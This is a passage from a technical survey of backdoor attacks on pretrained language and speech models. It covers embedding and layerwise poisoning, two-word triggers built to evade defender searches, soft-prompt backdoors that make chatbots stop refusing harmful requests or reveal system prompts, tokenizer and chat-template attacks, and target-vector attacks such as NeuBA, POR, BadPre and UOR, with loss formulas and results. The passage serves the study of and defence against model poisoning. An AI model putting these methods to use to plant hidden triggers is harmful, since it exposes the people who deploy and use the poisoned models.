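Someone who retrains the whole model on unrelated text will damage it. Training one row carries no such risk, so Yang and colleagues asked whether the attacker needs data for the task at all. They support the idea with what they call the Data-Free Attacking Theorem. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of all possible word sequences, $\mathcal{D}$ the user's dataset, $x^*$ the trigger, $y_T$ the target label and $f^*$ the backdoored model. Write $x \oplus x^*$ for the text $x$ with the trigger inserted. Then

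$$f^*(x\oplus x^*) = y_T \ \text{ for all } x\in\mathcal{S} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f^*(z\oplus x^*) = y_T \ \text{ for all } z\in\mathcal{D}.$$

This is true because the user's sentences are word sequences, so $\mathcal{D}$ is part of $\mathcal{S}$. But nobody can check the premise, because a vocabulary of 30,000 words allows about $6\times10^{44}$ sequences of ten words. The practical version, Data-Free Embedding Poisoning (DFEP), uses 20,000 passages of Wikipedia text instead. The attacker inserts the trigger into each passage and trains the trigger's embedding row as before. The theorem explains why this might work, but only experiments can show whether 20,000 passages are enough.

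On BERT, data-free embedding poisoning (DFEP) with Wikipedia text reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% on SST-2, 98.6% on IMDb and 99.9% on Amazon reviews, with clean accuracy unchanged. Plain poisoning with the same text cut clean accuracy on IMDb to 50.1%, which is about chance. DFEP also reached 100% ASR on two tasks that compare a pair of texts, such as deciding whether two questions mean the same thing.

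Embedding poisoning worked better when the attacker trained on longer texts. Against a model for Amazon reviews, which average 79 words, it succeeded 73.1% of the time when trained on SST-2 sentences, which average 10 words. With 300-word Wikipedia passages, it succeeded 99.9% of the time, even though the passages are unrelated to reviews. An embedding row trained on short sentences can probably outweigh only a few other words.

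The attacker in DFEP has no task data but needs the finished classifier to compute the loss for the target label. Yang and colleagues tested DFEP only on finished models that the user deploys unchanged. It is unknown whether an embedding row trained on Wikipedia text would still work after the user fine-tuned the model.

### Embedding poisoning after fine-tuning

The fine-tuning tests used ordinary embedding poisoning with real sentiment data. The user trained the attacked model for three passes through clean data and kept the version with the best clean accuracy. The table gives the ASR after this training, in per cent. RIPPLES is Kurita and colleagues' combination of embedding surgery and RIPPLe.

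| User's task and attacker's data | No backdoor | Plain poisoning | RIPPLES | Embedding poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, same data | 7.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| SST-2, IMDb | 7.2 | 94.2 | 99.5 | 100 |
| IMDb, same data | 8.7 | 98.6 | 98.1 | 98.8 |
| IMDb, SST-2 | 8.7 | 34.6 | 98.2 | 98.3 |

Embedding poisoning differs clearly from plain poisoning only in the last row. RIPPLES does just as well there, but it lowered clean accuracy to 88.6%, compared with 93.7% for embedding poisoning and 93.4% for a clean model.

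The 34.6% figure is weaker evidence about the method's value than it seems, because the plain-poisoning baseline is unstable. With IMDb as the attacker's data and SST-2 as the user's task, Yang and colleagues got 94.2% from plain poisoning, whereas Kurita and colleagues had got 14.5%. Different training choices can evidently move the baseline by about 80 points.

Both tasks are also two-way sentiment classification. The attacker trains the trigger's embedding row to produce a strongly positive or negative signal in the layers above, and the user's fine-tuning keeps those layers sensitive to sentiment. Fine-tuning for spam detection would not reinforce that sensitivity, and the results do not cover that case.

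### Poisoning every layer

Li, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, studied the model's layers instead of its embedding table. Earlier attackers computed the poisoning loss from the output of BERT's last layer, and Li and colleagues argue that this changes mainly the upper layers. Fine-tuning also changes mainly the upper layers, since the lower ones tend to hold general knowledge about language that is useful for any task. The backdoor is therefore in the layers where fine-tuning damages it most.

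Their remedy is to apply the loss at every layer. BERT produces a vector for the start marker after each layer, though normally only the last one goes to the classifier. Let $H^i$ be this vector after layer $i$ for a clean text and $\hat H^i$ the one for the same text with the trigger. A single classifier $F$, shared by all layers, reads each vector, and the attacker minimises

$$\sum_i \Big[\mathcal{L}_P\big(F(\hat H^i), Y^T\big) + \mathcal{L}_{FT}\big(F(H^i), Y\big)\Big],$$

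where $Y^T$ is the target label and $Y$ the correct one. (The paper prints $H^i$ and $\hat H^i$ the other way round, which would give clean texts the attacker's label, so this is presumably a slip.) The first layer now has to produce a vector that already gives the backdoor's answer, and so does every layer after it.

To locate the backdoor after fine-tuning, Li and colleagues fed each layer's start-marker vector to the classifier. The backdoor still worked in the lower layers and had faded only in the top few. They also measured how far the vector moved when they swapped the trigger for another rare string. With RIPPLe, it moved only in the upper layers, while with layerwise poisoning it moved from the first layers on.

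They conclude that fine-tuning changes only the top layers, but their evidence doesn't fully support this because they measured the model's vectors and not the change in its weights. Gradients from clean data also reach the lower layers, so those layers only tend to stay stable, whereas the embedding row of a word absent from the fine-tuning data has a gradient of exactly zero. A backdoor in the lower layers also has to act through the upper layers, which do change.

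### Results at a high learning rate

At the usual learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$, the backdoors from all the methods survived fine-tuning on SST-2. They began to fade at $5\times10^{-5}$, and the ASR of plain poisoning and RIPPLe fell below 50% at $7\times10^{-5}$. The main comparison on sentiment uses $10^{-4}$, which is above the normal range for BERT and close to the point where training stops working properly. The table gives ASR in per cent after three passes at that rate, with one trigger per text.

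| User's task and attacker's data | No backdoor | Plain poisoning | RIPPLe | Layerwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, same data | 8.9 | 12.0 | 18.0 | 56.5 |
| SST-2, IMDb | 8.9 | 14.4 | 16.0 | 51.0 |
| IMDb, same data | 8.6 | 17.7 | 24.5 | 44.0 |
| IMDb, SST-2 | 8.6 | 11.0 | 11.5 | 15.0 |

On SST-2, the backdoor from layerwise poisoning still worked about half the time, while those from earlier methods succeeded little more often than a clean model makes errors. The high learning rate also reduced the user's accuracy. When the attacker used SST-2 data, accuracy was 89.5% for the layerwise model and 90.4% after plain poisoning, compared with 92.5% for the clean model.

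Two details make the comparison less decisive. Li and colleagues left embedding surgery out of RIPPLe because they thought including it would be unfair. Surgery supplied much of the lasting effect in Kurita and colleagues' own tests, so the table lacks the strongest earlier attack. The no-backdoor rates are also within a tenth of a point of those Yang and colleagues had published for their clean models, so they may not come from a clean model that Li and colleagues fine-tuned at $10^{-4}$. Harsh fine-tuning can raise the no-backdoor rate.

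The 15% on IMDb is only about six points above the clean rate, so the attack failed there. IMDb reviews average 230 words, which dilute the effect of a single trigger. The ASR rose to 40.4% with five triggers in each review and 55.7% with ten. Plain poisoning also rose, to 37.0% with ten triggers, but RIPPLe reached only 17.5%. Ten copies of a nonsense string in a film review would be easy for a reader to notice.

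### Triggers made of two words

A defender can test a model for single-word triggers by inserting each word of the vocabulary into a few clean sentences and looking for one that makes the model assign them all to the same class. Yang and colleagues recommend this check themselves. Li and colleagues designed a combinatorial trigger to defeat it. Their backdoor works only when the text contains both of two rare strings, such as "cf" and "bb". With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, a defender would have to test about 450 million pairs instead of 30,000 single words.

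If the attacker poisoned the model only with texts containing both strings, it might learn to respond to "cf" by itself. The attacker therefore adds a third term to the loss at every layer, using texts that contain only one of the two strings and keep their correct label. The term is $\mathcal{L}_{FT}(F(\tilde H^i), Y)$, where $\tilde H^i$ is the start-marker vector of such a text. In one example from the paper, the model rated a positive film review as 98% likely to be positive, both before and after "cf" was inserted. With both "cf" and "bb" in the sentence, it rated the review as 99% likely to be negative.

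Pairs worked less well than single words on sentiment. On SST-2 at the high learning rate, the ASR for pairs was 54.5% when the attacker used the same data and 42.0% when the attacker used IMDb, compared with 56.5% and 51.0% for single words. On spam detection, with a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$, pairs worked better. When the user and the attacker both had the Enron emails, the ASR was 72.4% for pairs and 48.4% for single words. When the attacker had only Lingspam, it was 32.2% and 2.4%. Li and colleagues suspect that the model has to learn a connection between the two strings and that fine-tuning does not easily erase it, but they did not test this explanation.

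*A Survey on Backdoor Attack and Defense in Natural Language Processing* (Sheng, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes other attacks whose triggers need several words at once. This hides the trigger from a search and makes an ordinary user less likely to set off the backdoor by accident.

### Embedding attacks on large language models

The zero-gradient argument holds for a classifier like BERT, but not for every large language model. A model that predicts the next token also has an output vector for each token, and every training step slightly changes the vectors of the wrong tokens to lower their scores, including tokens that never occur in the data. Some models use one table for both input embeddings and output vectors, so full fine-tuning slightly changes the trigger's row even if the trigger is absent from the data. Standard LoRA training leaves the table unchanged.

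Yang, Backes and colleagues (2024), in *SOS! Soft Prompt Attack Against Open-Source Large Language Models*, applied embedding poisoning to chatbots with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The attacker freezes the model, trains one or more free vectors until they produce the desired output, and then writes them into the embedding rows of tokens of their choice. With ten training examples, the attack made Vicuna-7B reply with the attacker's sentence to 999 of 1,000 triggered prompts. With a similar vector, the model refused only 4 of 100 harmful requests. These figures are for the model as the attacker releases it, before any later fine-tuning.

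*EmbedX* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) first trains a free vector, as in SOS, but goes further by training the model itself to respond to that vector. The attacker can then turn any word into a trigger by moving the word's embedding close to the vector. This takes about half a second, while retraining the model for a new trigger takes several minutes. Words in different languages can set off the same backdoor. The paper also includes a fine-tuning test. According to the review *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), the main limitation is that the attacker needs direct access to the embedding layer, but an attacker who publishes a checkpoint already has that access.

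Yan and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored EmbedX model on 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 extra examples. The attack success rate was 100%, 100% and 87%, compared with 88%, 75% and 64% for plain poisoning. But EmbedX's clean accuracy was 96%, 69% and 48%, and with plain poisoning it ended at 17%. No user would keep a model that inaccurate, so the 87% does not show how well the backdoor would survive normal fine-tuning. The fine-tuning sets were also small, since SST-2 alone has more than 60,000 examples. Yan and colleagues say the attack may become less stable with large datasets.

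They also tested the 2021 method of changing one embedding row, which reached an ASR of 72.5%, against 99.0% for EmbedX. Given the SOS result, the lower ASR probably reflects how they set up the older attack more than a limit on what changing only the embeddings can achieve.

A trigger that is not a word has no embedding row of its own that fine-tuning could leave unchanged. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) uses the length of the input as the trigger, through the positional encoding that marks each token's place in the text. The attacker trained a model to reveal its system prompt, the deployer's hidden instructions, when the input reached a certain length. After the user fine-tuned the model to classify news articles, the ASR was about 40%. Accuracy on the new task was 91.6%, against 91.7% when the user started from a clean model, so an ordinary test would not have exposed the backdoor. The attack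 may have weakened so much because every text in the user's data has a length, but one experiment is not enough to confirm this.

### Attacks through the tokenizer

The tokenizer splits text into tokens and gives each one its row number in the embedding matrix. It comes with the checkpoint, usually as a separate file, and most users never look at it.

*When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) describes an attack on developers who combine models with different vocabularies. If a token exists only in model A, a tool has to create an embedding for it in model B. Common tools express the token's embedding in A as a weighted sum of the embeddings of tokens that both models share, then apply the same weights to those tokens' embeddings in B. For example, two shared tokens might have the vectors $(1, 0.1)$ and $(-1, 0.1)$ in A, but $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ in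 B. Their sum is $(0, 0.2)$ in A, which is nearly zero, but $(1.4, 1.4)$ in B. The attacker can therefore add a token to A that does nothing there but dominates B's output after the transfer.

This attack needs no trigger, so it is not quite a backdoor. Model B starts producing the attacker's token, which could be an insult, in reply to ordinary prompts. In 10 of the 20 pairs of small models tested, the token appeared in at least half of B's replies on one or more sets of prompts, but in 5% or less of A's.

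Liu and colleagues tested fine-tuning on two models of about half a billion parameters. They trained LoRAs on three common datasets and measured how often the token still appeared. It mostly disappeared on prompts like the fine-tuning data, but it still appeared in more than 87% of continuations of Wikipedia passages, whichever dataset they had used. A developer who fine-tuned on mathematics problems and tested on more mathematics problems could easily conclude that the token was gone.

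An attacker can also plant a backdoor without changing the weights. *Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models* (2023) describes a tokenizer that swaps two words' row numbers in the embedding table, or inserts an extra negative word whenever a politician's name appears. If the user fine-tunes with the same tokenizer, the model can learn to interpret a swapped word correctly, but only if that word is in the training data. *BadTemplate* (2026) hides the backdoor in the chat template, the pattern stored with the tokenizer that wraps each user message before it reaches the model. Fine-tuning might change how the model responds to text that the template adds, but the template stays in place until the user replaces it.

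## Triggers tied to fixed output vectors, for any later task

RIPPLe, embedding poisoning and layerwise poisoning all need a target label, such as "positive" or "not spam", because the attacker trains the backdoor with the loss for that label. An attacker who publishes a general-purpose encoder often has no such label. One user may sort news articles by topic and another may look for spam, and the classes aren't defined until the user adds a classifier.

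An attacker who doesn't know the later task can still control the encoder's output, which the classifier will read. The attacker can pick a fixed vector, called the target representation, and train the encoder to produce it for any input that contains the trigger. The classifier then receives the same vector for every triggered input and gives them all the same label. The attacker cannot choose that label in advance, but can plant several triggers with different vectors, check which label each one gives in the finished system, and use the trigger that gives the desired label. *Patronus* (2025), a paper on defending language models, groups together three attacks of this type. NeuBA and POR use vectors chosen by hand, while the later UOR learns them.

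### NeuBA: an extra pretraining task

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, called their version the neuron-level backdoor attack, or NeuBA. The attacker continues the model's ordinary pretraining and adds one more task to it, so the total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{BD} + \mathcal{L}_{PT}.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{PT}$ is the usual pretraining loss, which keeps the model useful. $\mathcal{L}_{BD}$ is the backdoor loss, which is low when the output representation of an input with trigger $t_i$ is close to that trigger's target vector $v_i$. Neither loss uses downstream labels.

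For text, Zhang and colleagues used six triggers, the symbols ≈, ≡, ∈, ⊆, ⊕ and ⊗, which are rare in ordinary writing. *UOR* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), which later used NeuBA as a baseline, describes NeuBA's six target vectors as orthogonal, meaning that the inner product of any two is zero.

Zhang and colleagues tested NeuBA on two language models, BERT and its variant RoBERTa, and on two image models, the convolutional network VGGNet and the transformer ViT. After the user's fine-tuning, the best trigger for each class had an attack success rate (ASR) of about 92% or higher. An attacker who can send test inputs to the finished system can find the best triggers the same way, so the figure is a fair estimate of what that attacker could do, but it does not show that all six triggers work. Zhang and colleagues also tried several defences, and in the 2023 journal version they name pruning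 the affected neurons as the promising one.

### How the user's classifier picks the label

The classifier has a row of weights $w_c$ and a bias $b_c$ for each label $c$. It gives an output representation $h$ the scores $s_c = w_c^\top h + b_c$ and predicts the label with the highest score. For a triggered input, $h$ is the target vector $v$, so the predicted label depends on the weights $w_c$ and biases $b_c$.

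The user's training says almost nothing about what label $v$ should have. In plain gradient descent, a clean example with output representation $h_t$ changes each row by some multiple $a_{c,t}$ of $h_t$. After training, the score of the target vector is therefore

$$s_c(v) = w_c^{\text{start}\top} v + \sum_t a_{c,t}\, h_t^\top v + b_c.$$

The software fills the starting rows with random numbers. If the clean vectors $h_t$ have small inner products with $v$, the middle term is small and the random start largely decides which label wins. Zhang and colleagues saw this in their experiments, where the label attached to a trigger changed with the classifier's random start. (The formula ignores weight decay, and full fine-tuning also moves the encoder's output somewhat away from $v$.)

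The random starting weights give one label only a slight preference. BERT's standard code draws them with a standard deviation of 0.02. If $v$ consists of 768 ones, each label's starting score has a standard deviation of $0.02\sqrt{768} \approx 0.55$, and the scores of two labels typically differ by about 0.78. A gap of that size gives the preferred label a probability of about 69%, so the other terms can still reverse the preference.

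The attacker plants several triggers because of this randomness. If each of six triggers independently had an equal chance of producing either of two labels, the chance that none produced the attacker's target label would be 1 in 64.

The attacker still has to find out which trigger gives which label. Earlier attackers fed the trigger alone to the finished model and noted the predicted label. Du and colleagues found that this sometimes misleads, because the model may classify the trigger alone differently from a text that contains it. They instead insert the trigger into a set of ordinary texts for the task and take the most common prediction.

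Work on defenses also suggests that clean inputs stay far from the target vectors. In *Expose Backdoors on the Way*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022) measured how far each input's vectors were from those of clean inputs at every layer of a fine-tuned BERT. On SST-2, their test flagged every input with a NeuBA trigger and 4.5% of clean inputs. The test uses only each input's most unusual layer, so this result doesn't prove that the last layer's vector stands out.

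### Opposite vectors, bias and batch normalization

An attacker can rely less on luck by choosing related vectors. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (Shen, Ji and colleagues, 2021) proposes giving two triggers opposite vectors, $v$ and $-v$. In a linear classifier without a bias term, negating the vector reverses the sign of every score.

Suppose the encoder outputs two numbers, and the classifier's row for "positive" is $(0.5, -0.2)$ and its row for "negative" is $(-0.1, 0.3)$. The vector $v = (1, 1)$ scores 0.3 for "positive" and 0.2 for "negative", so its trigger gives "positive". The vector $-v$ scores $-0.3$ and $-0.2$, so its trigger gives "negative". With two labels, an opposite pair always covers both unless their scores tie. With more than two labels, the winner on $-v$ is the label that scored lowest on $v$, so one pair reaches exactly two labels.

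A bias can break this. Add 0.3 to the score for "negative" in the example. The vector $v$ now scores 0.3 against 0.5, and $-v$ scores $-0.3$ against 0.1, so both triggers give "negative". In general, the pair keeps opposite labels only if

$$\lvert (w_1 - w_2)^\top v \rvert > \lvert b_1 - b_2 \rvert.$$

Here the left side is 0.1 and the right side is 0.3. Making the target vector five times as long raises the left side to 0.5 and restores the opposite labels. Shen and colleagues acknowledge the bias but argue that $-v$ is the best available choice, since the attacker cannot see or change the user's classifier.

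Batch normalization seems to cause a similar problem in image models. A batch normalization layer subtracts a mean from each neuron's activity and divides the result by a measure of spread, both estimated from the training data. Zhang and colleagues found that in a model with these layers, all the triggers tended to produce the same class. They could only guess at the cause, but the bias example suggests a possible one. During fine-tuning, the layers adjust their means to the user's clean images. This may shift the output representation of every triggered image by about the same vector $s$, whichever trigger it contains. An opposite pair then has the scores $w_c^\top v + w_c^\top s$ and $-w_c^\top v + w_c^\top s$. The shared term acts as a bias and, if large enough, determines the label for every trigger.

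### POR: a frozen copy keeps clean outputs normal

Shen and colleagues call their target vectors predefined output representations, and others call the attack POR. It differs from NeuBA in how it protects the model's ordinary abilities. The attacker makes two copies of a downloaded model, freezes one as a reference, and trains the other. For clean text, the trained copy has to reproduce the reference's vector for every token:

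$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} = \sum_i \mathrm{MSE}(T_i, T_i').$$

$T_i$ is the trained copy's vector for token $i$, $T_i'$ is the reference's, and MSE is the mean squared difference between their entries. For text with a trigger, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{trigger}} = \sum_{i\notin\mathcal{T}} \mathrm{MSE}(T_i, T_i') + \sum_{i\in\mathcal{T}} \mathrm{MSE}(T_i, V).$$

$\mathcal{T}$ is the set of tokens whose vectors the user's classifier will read, usually just the start marker, and $V$ is the target vector. Without the clean-text loss, the model would start to produce $V$ for clean text too. The attacker doesn't need the model's original pretraining task or any labels. Shen and colleagues used 100,000 clean Wikipedia passages and 20,000 more for each trigger, with the trigger inserted five times in each passage.

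"Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All" compared POR with RIPPLES, which was trained on SST-2 film reviews. For each method, it measured the average number of trigger copies needed to change a text's label after a user had fine-tuned BERT on a new task. A lower number means a stronger backdoor.

| User's task | RIPPLES | POR |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, SST-2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sentiment, Amazon | 2.35 | 1.30 |
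| Sentiment, IMDb | 4.03 | 1.53 |
| Abusive posts, Twitter | 6.27 | 1.14 |
| Spam, Enron | 9.30 | 5.02 |
| Spam, Lingspam | 8.85 | 6.17 |

The methods perform equally well on film reviews, the task RIPPLES had trained for. POR's advantage is largest on abusive posts, where a backdoor built for film reviews is of little use. Spam is the hardest case, as it was for Kurita and colleagues. The user's fine-tuning was fairly light, at about 8,000 examples per task.

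Unlike the backdoors in the previous section, the POR backdoor is in the layers above the embedding table. When Shen and colleagues replaced the backdoored model's embedding table with the clean model's, triggered text still produced the same output as before, with a cosine similarity of 1.00. When they put the backdoored table into a clean model, the trigger had almost no effect. The attack had greatly increased the start marker's attention to the trigger in the upper half of the network. Restoring the original embeddings would remove embedding poisoning but not this backdoor.

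Some classifiers, such as those for named entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and organisations), read every token instead of just the start marker. For this task, the attacker ties all the tokens of a triggered text to the target vector. On a standard dataset, accuracy on named entities fell from 98.47% to 0% with one trigger and 0.05% with another, because the model labelled them as ordinary words. Most tokens are ordinary words, so the classifier probably favours that label when its input carries no information.

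Shen and colleagues uploaded their backdoored models, clearly marked as such, to Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing checkpoints. The company published them without objection and confirmed that the threat was serious.

### Spacing the target vectors

For tasks with many labels, one pair of opposite vectors is not enough. Shen and colleagues tried two ways of choosing a larger set, both using vectors made of blocks of 1s and −1s.

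In the first, POR-1, each vector has one more positive block than the one before. With three blocks, the vectors are (−, −, −), (+, −, −), (+, +, −) and (+, +, +), where each sign stands for a block of identical entries. The experiments used eight blocks of 96 entries, which gives nine vectors for nine triggers. Shen and colleagues expected the gradual change to keep the vectors from all falling on the boundary between two classes.

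The second, POR-2, uses every combination of signs. With three blocks of 256 numbers, this gives eight vectors, which lie at the corners of a cube and form four opposite pairs. The staircase has only one opposite pair, its two ends.

Shen and colleagues then measured coverage, the share of a task's labels that at least one trigger reaches, and averaged it over ten rounds of planting the backdoors and fine-tuning. The table compares it with the coverage expected by chance, which is $1 - (1 - 1/C)^n$ if each of $n$ triggers independently falls on one of $C$ equally likely labels.

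| Task | Labels | POR-1 | Chance | POR-2 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 4 | 75% | 92% | 95% | 90% |
| Subjects | 4 | 77.5% | 92% | 90% | 90% |
| YouTube | 9 | 45.6% | 65% | 67.8% | 61% |
| YouTube, twice the triggers | 9 | 58% | 86% | 82% | 85% |

The staircase covers far fewer labels than chance would, because neighbouring vectors differ in only one block of eight. Their cosine similarity is therefore 0.75, and a classifier will often give them the same label. POR-2 covers about as many labels as chance would.

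Shen and colleagues say POR-2's higher coverage confirms that the regions of the different labels are spread evenly through the output space. This is less certain because independent random labels would produce nearly the same coverage. In practice, an attacker should avoid similar vectors and plant more triggers. Even with 16 triggers, POR-2 missed an average of about one or two of the nine YouTube labels, so an attacker who wanted one particular label might still have no trigger that produced it. Du and colleagues make this their main objection to hand-picked vectors. UOR and TransTroj, the attack on image encoders by Wang and colleagues, choose the vectors in other ways.

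### Later tests of NeuBA

Other researchers have not always reproduced NeuBA's results. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned the NeuBA team's backdoored model from Hugging Face, as well as a POR model that used the same six symbols, and inserted each trigger once at the start of the text. The table gives the ASR in per cent.

| Trigger | NeuBA, released model | POR |
|---|---|---|
| ≈ | 24.4 | 96.0 |
| ≡ | 98.7 | 59.8 |
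| ∈ | 29.8 | 61.2 |
| ⊆ | 7.6 | 63.7 |
| ⊕ | 6.5 | 90.4 |
| ⊗ | 18.7 | 98.7 |
| Average | 31.0 | 78.3 |

NeuBA would still do poorly here if we took the best trigger for each class, as Zhang and colleagues did. Only ≡ works well, and it can cover only one class, so the best ASR on any other class is at most 29.8%. Two versions of NeuBA that Shen and colleagues trained averaged 31% and 36%. The inventors of a rival method ran these tests. The trigger's position also seems to matter a great deal. One ≡ at the start of a text almost always changed the label, but at random positions it took more than four copies on average.

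In the newest test, on image models, *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) used NeuBA as a baseline and fine-tuned all the weights of the backdoored models. The paper counts NeuBA as an untargeted attack, so its ASR is the share of triggered images that the model misclassifies. For ResNet-50, a convolutional network, fine-tuning on satellite images in 45 classes reduced the ASR from 97.8% to 7.5%.

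The first number is nearly meaningless because the model had not yet learned the task and also misclassified about 92% of clean images. The second is about the error rate expected without an attack. The same pattern appears in other models. For example, a CLIP model that classified tissue samples from a hospital outside its training data misclassified 5.6% of clean images and 5.6% of triggered ones. For DINOv2, an image encoder trained without labels, the rates were 0.9% and 2.0%. NeuBA's triggers had practically no effect after this fine-tuning.

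Batch normalization cannot be the whole explanation, because ResNet-50 uses it but the CLIP and DINOv2 models, which are transformers, do not. Jin and colleagues argue that NeuBA depends on parts of the encoder staying frozen. Whatever the cause, the 92% that Zhang and colleagues reported for older models is a poor guide to current vision encoders whose users train every weight.

### BadPre: damage in place of a chosen label

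An attacker can also make the model fail without aiming for a particular label. *BadPre* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2021) does this through BERT's own pretraining task, in which the model predicts hidden words. The attacker inserts a rare string such as "cf" into some of the training sentences and replaces the correct answer for the hidden word with a random word. Clean sentences keep their correct answers, so the model learns to produce useful vectors for clean text and misleading ones for triggered text. BadPre has no target vector, and its training doesn't steer different triggers towards different labels.

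They fine-tuned the resulting BERT on ten downstream tasks. On clean text, most scores fell by less than 1% compared with a clean BERT, and the largest drop was from 65.7% to 60.7%. The table shows some of the scores on triggered text. For tasks with two input texts, the trigger is in the first.

| Task | Clean BERT | BadPre |
|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment (SST-2) | 92.2 | 51.3 |
| Does this sentence answer the question? (QNLI) | 90.1 | 50.5 |
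| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI, three labels) | 83.9 | 33.0 |
| Do two sentences mean the same? (MRPC) | 81.4 | 31.6 |
| Finding answers in a passage (SQuAD) | 75.0 | 60.9 |
| Named entity recognition | 88.0 | 40.9 |

Chen, Meng and colleagues also tested grammar judgement, scored by the correlation between the model's answers and the correct ones. On sentences containing a trigger, BadPre scored zero and a clean BERT scored 32. The clean BERT scored 54 without the triggers, so about 22 points of the drop from 54 to zero come from the inserted nonsense word, which makes a sentence ungrammatical.

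An untargeted attack should ideally make every answer wrong, but with BadPre, half the triggered SST-2 reviews still get the correct label. The scores look more like those of a model that always gives the same answer. On MRPC, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall for the answer "same meaning", drops to zero, so the model never correctly gives that answer. On SST-2, QNLI and MNLI, accuracy is close to what one fixed answer would earn when the labels are about equally common. But on a test of whether two online questions are duplicates, accuracy is 54% and F1 is 62%, which no single fixed answer could produce.

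In many classification tasks, BadPre may have much the same effect as one NeuBA trigger, since all triggered inputs get one label. But if that label is "spam", a spammer gains nothing from BadPre. NeuBA and POR plant triggers with different vectors so that at least one is likely to give "not spam". Du and colleagues argue that BadPre is not really a backdoor attack, because it disrupts the model without activating particular labels.

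The choice of wrong answers mattered. When Chen, Meng and colleagues used antonyms instead of random words, so that a hidden "good" became "bad", the backdoor did not carry over, and the fine-tuned model was still 92.3% accurate on triggered reviews. They suspect this is because antonyms, unlike random words, fit the same contexts as the words they replace. A model trained to predict "bad" where "good" belongs still has to represent the sentence's meaning, so its vectors remain useful to the user's classifier.

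Damaging the output is a more natural aim when the downstream task may have no class labels, as in speech transcription or translation. Yun, Ronen and Sharif (2026), in *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers*, combine this aim with a target representation. They train a speech encoder, HuBERT or WavLM, so that a recording with a siren in the background produces a vector of identical numbers in an early layer. The vector contains no information about what the speaker said, so no downstream model can recover the speech from it. They chose an early layer because some users feed their task model a mixture of all the layers' outputs, and a change in an early layer carries through to the later ones.

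After fine-tuning, the siren degraded performance on all nine downstream tasks that Yun and colleagues tested with HuBERT. In transcription, the share of words the system got wrong rose from 11.4% on clean recordings to 98.4% with the siren. A clean model got 14.4% wrong with the same siren, so the noise alone explains little of the increase. They also adapted POR to speech and searched for its best settings, but it reached only 59.4% with the siren and raised the error rate on clean recordings to 14.2%. When they played the speech and the siren from two loudspeakers a metre from a microphone, their own attack still caused an error rate of 83%, compared with 25% for a clean model.

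## Choosing target vectors that match the later task's classes

When target vectors are picked by hand, several triggers can produce the same label, leaving other labels without a trigger. Du and colleagues planted three triggers in BERT with POR-2, the better of the two POR versions, and fine-tuned the model to detect toxic Twitter posts. Each trigger had an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%, but all three produced the same label. If that label were "toxic", none of them could get an abusive post past the filter.

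Hand-picked vectors also lie far from those of ordinary text. *Patronus* compared BERT's output vectors for a text with and without a trigger. Their cosine similarity was 0.97 in a clean BERT and 0.08 in a backdoored one, where different texts with the same trigger had a similarity of 0.99. A defender can search for words that have these effects.

The attacker cannot fix this by training the model to keep each triggered text's vector close to that of its clean version. *Patronus* added such a loss term to NeuBA and POR, and their ASR after fine-tuning was low. This is expected because a classifier that receives nearly the same vector gives the same label. To look normal and still change the label, a trigger has to move the input's vector towards those of normal inputs from a different class.

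### UOR: learning where the vectors should go

Du and colleagues' attack, UOR (for "uniform and universal output representations"), addresses the problem of coverage. The attacker plants $n$ triggers without giving any of them a target vector. Training sorts the texts into $n+1$ groups, one for clean text and one for each trigger, pulls the vectors within a group together and pushes the groups apart. For text $i$ with vector $z_i$, the loss is the average over texts $p$ from the same group of

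$$-\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a\neq i}\exp(z_i\cdot z_a/\tau)}.$$

The sum covers all the other texts, and the temperature $\tau$, here 0.5, controls how strongly the loss reacts to differences in similarity. Suppose all vectors have length 1, and a triggered text has similarity 0.9 to another text with the same trigger, 0.1 to a clean text and −0.5 to a text with a different trigger. The loss is 0.23. If the text with the different trigger also had similarity 0.9, the loss would be 0.79, so training would push the vectors for the two triggers apart.

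A second loss keeps the vectors of clean text close to the ones a frozen clean model produces, much as in POR. The attacker needs no labels, and 30,000 Wikipedia passages were enough.

In an extended version, the attacker also uses the contrastive loss to choose the trigger words. Before changing any weights, they estimate how much each of the 5,000 rarest words in the vocabulary would lower the loss, and keep the best combination. Du and colleagues advise against alternating between this search and the backdoor training, since changing the trigger would waste the training on the previous one. The search chose some ordinary words, including "ljubljana" and "albanians". Someone writing about Slovenia could set off the backdoor by accident, which is much less likely with "cf".

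### Coverage of two labels and of many

Spreading the vectors improves the odds of reaching both labels of a two-way task, and some geometry shows by how much. Assume that the boundary between the labels passes through the origin in a random direction. Three triggers at right angles to one another all fall on the same side of it 25% of the time. If the three triggers and the clean group are spread as evenly as possible, each pair has a cosine similarity of $-1/3$, and the chance falls to

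$$\frac14-\frac{3}{2\pi}\arcsin\frac13\approx 9\%.$$

Real clean text does not form such a tidy group, so this is only a guide.

Du and colleagues planted three triggers in BERT and then fully fine-tuned it on six two-class tasks. The triggers reliably reached both labels on none of the tasks with NeuBA, one with POR-1, three with POR-2, five with UOR, and all six with UOR plus the word search. The six tasks include both spam datasets, the type of task where RIPPLe and POR had performed poorly.

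These counts are less reliable than they look. The figures are averages over five runs, yet several are exactly 50.00% with every trigger working perfectly, so all five runs must have put all the triggers on the same label. That would be very unlikely if each run had started from a new random classifier. Each task therefore probably amounts to one random draw, and the gap between POR-2 and UOR is two draws out of six.

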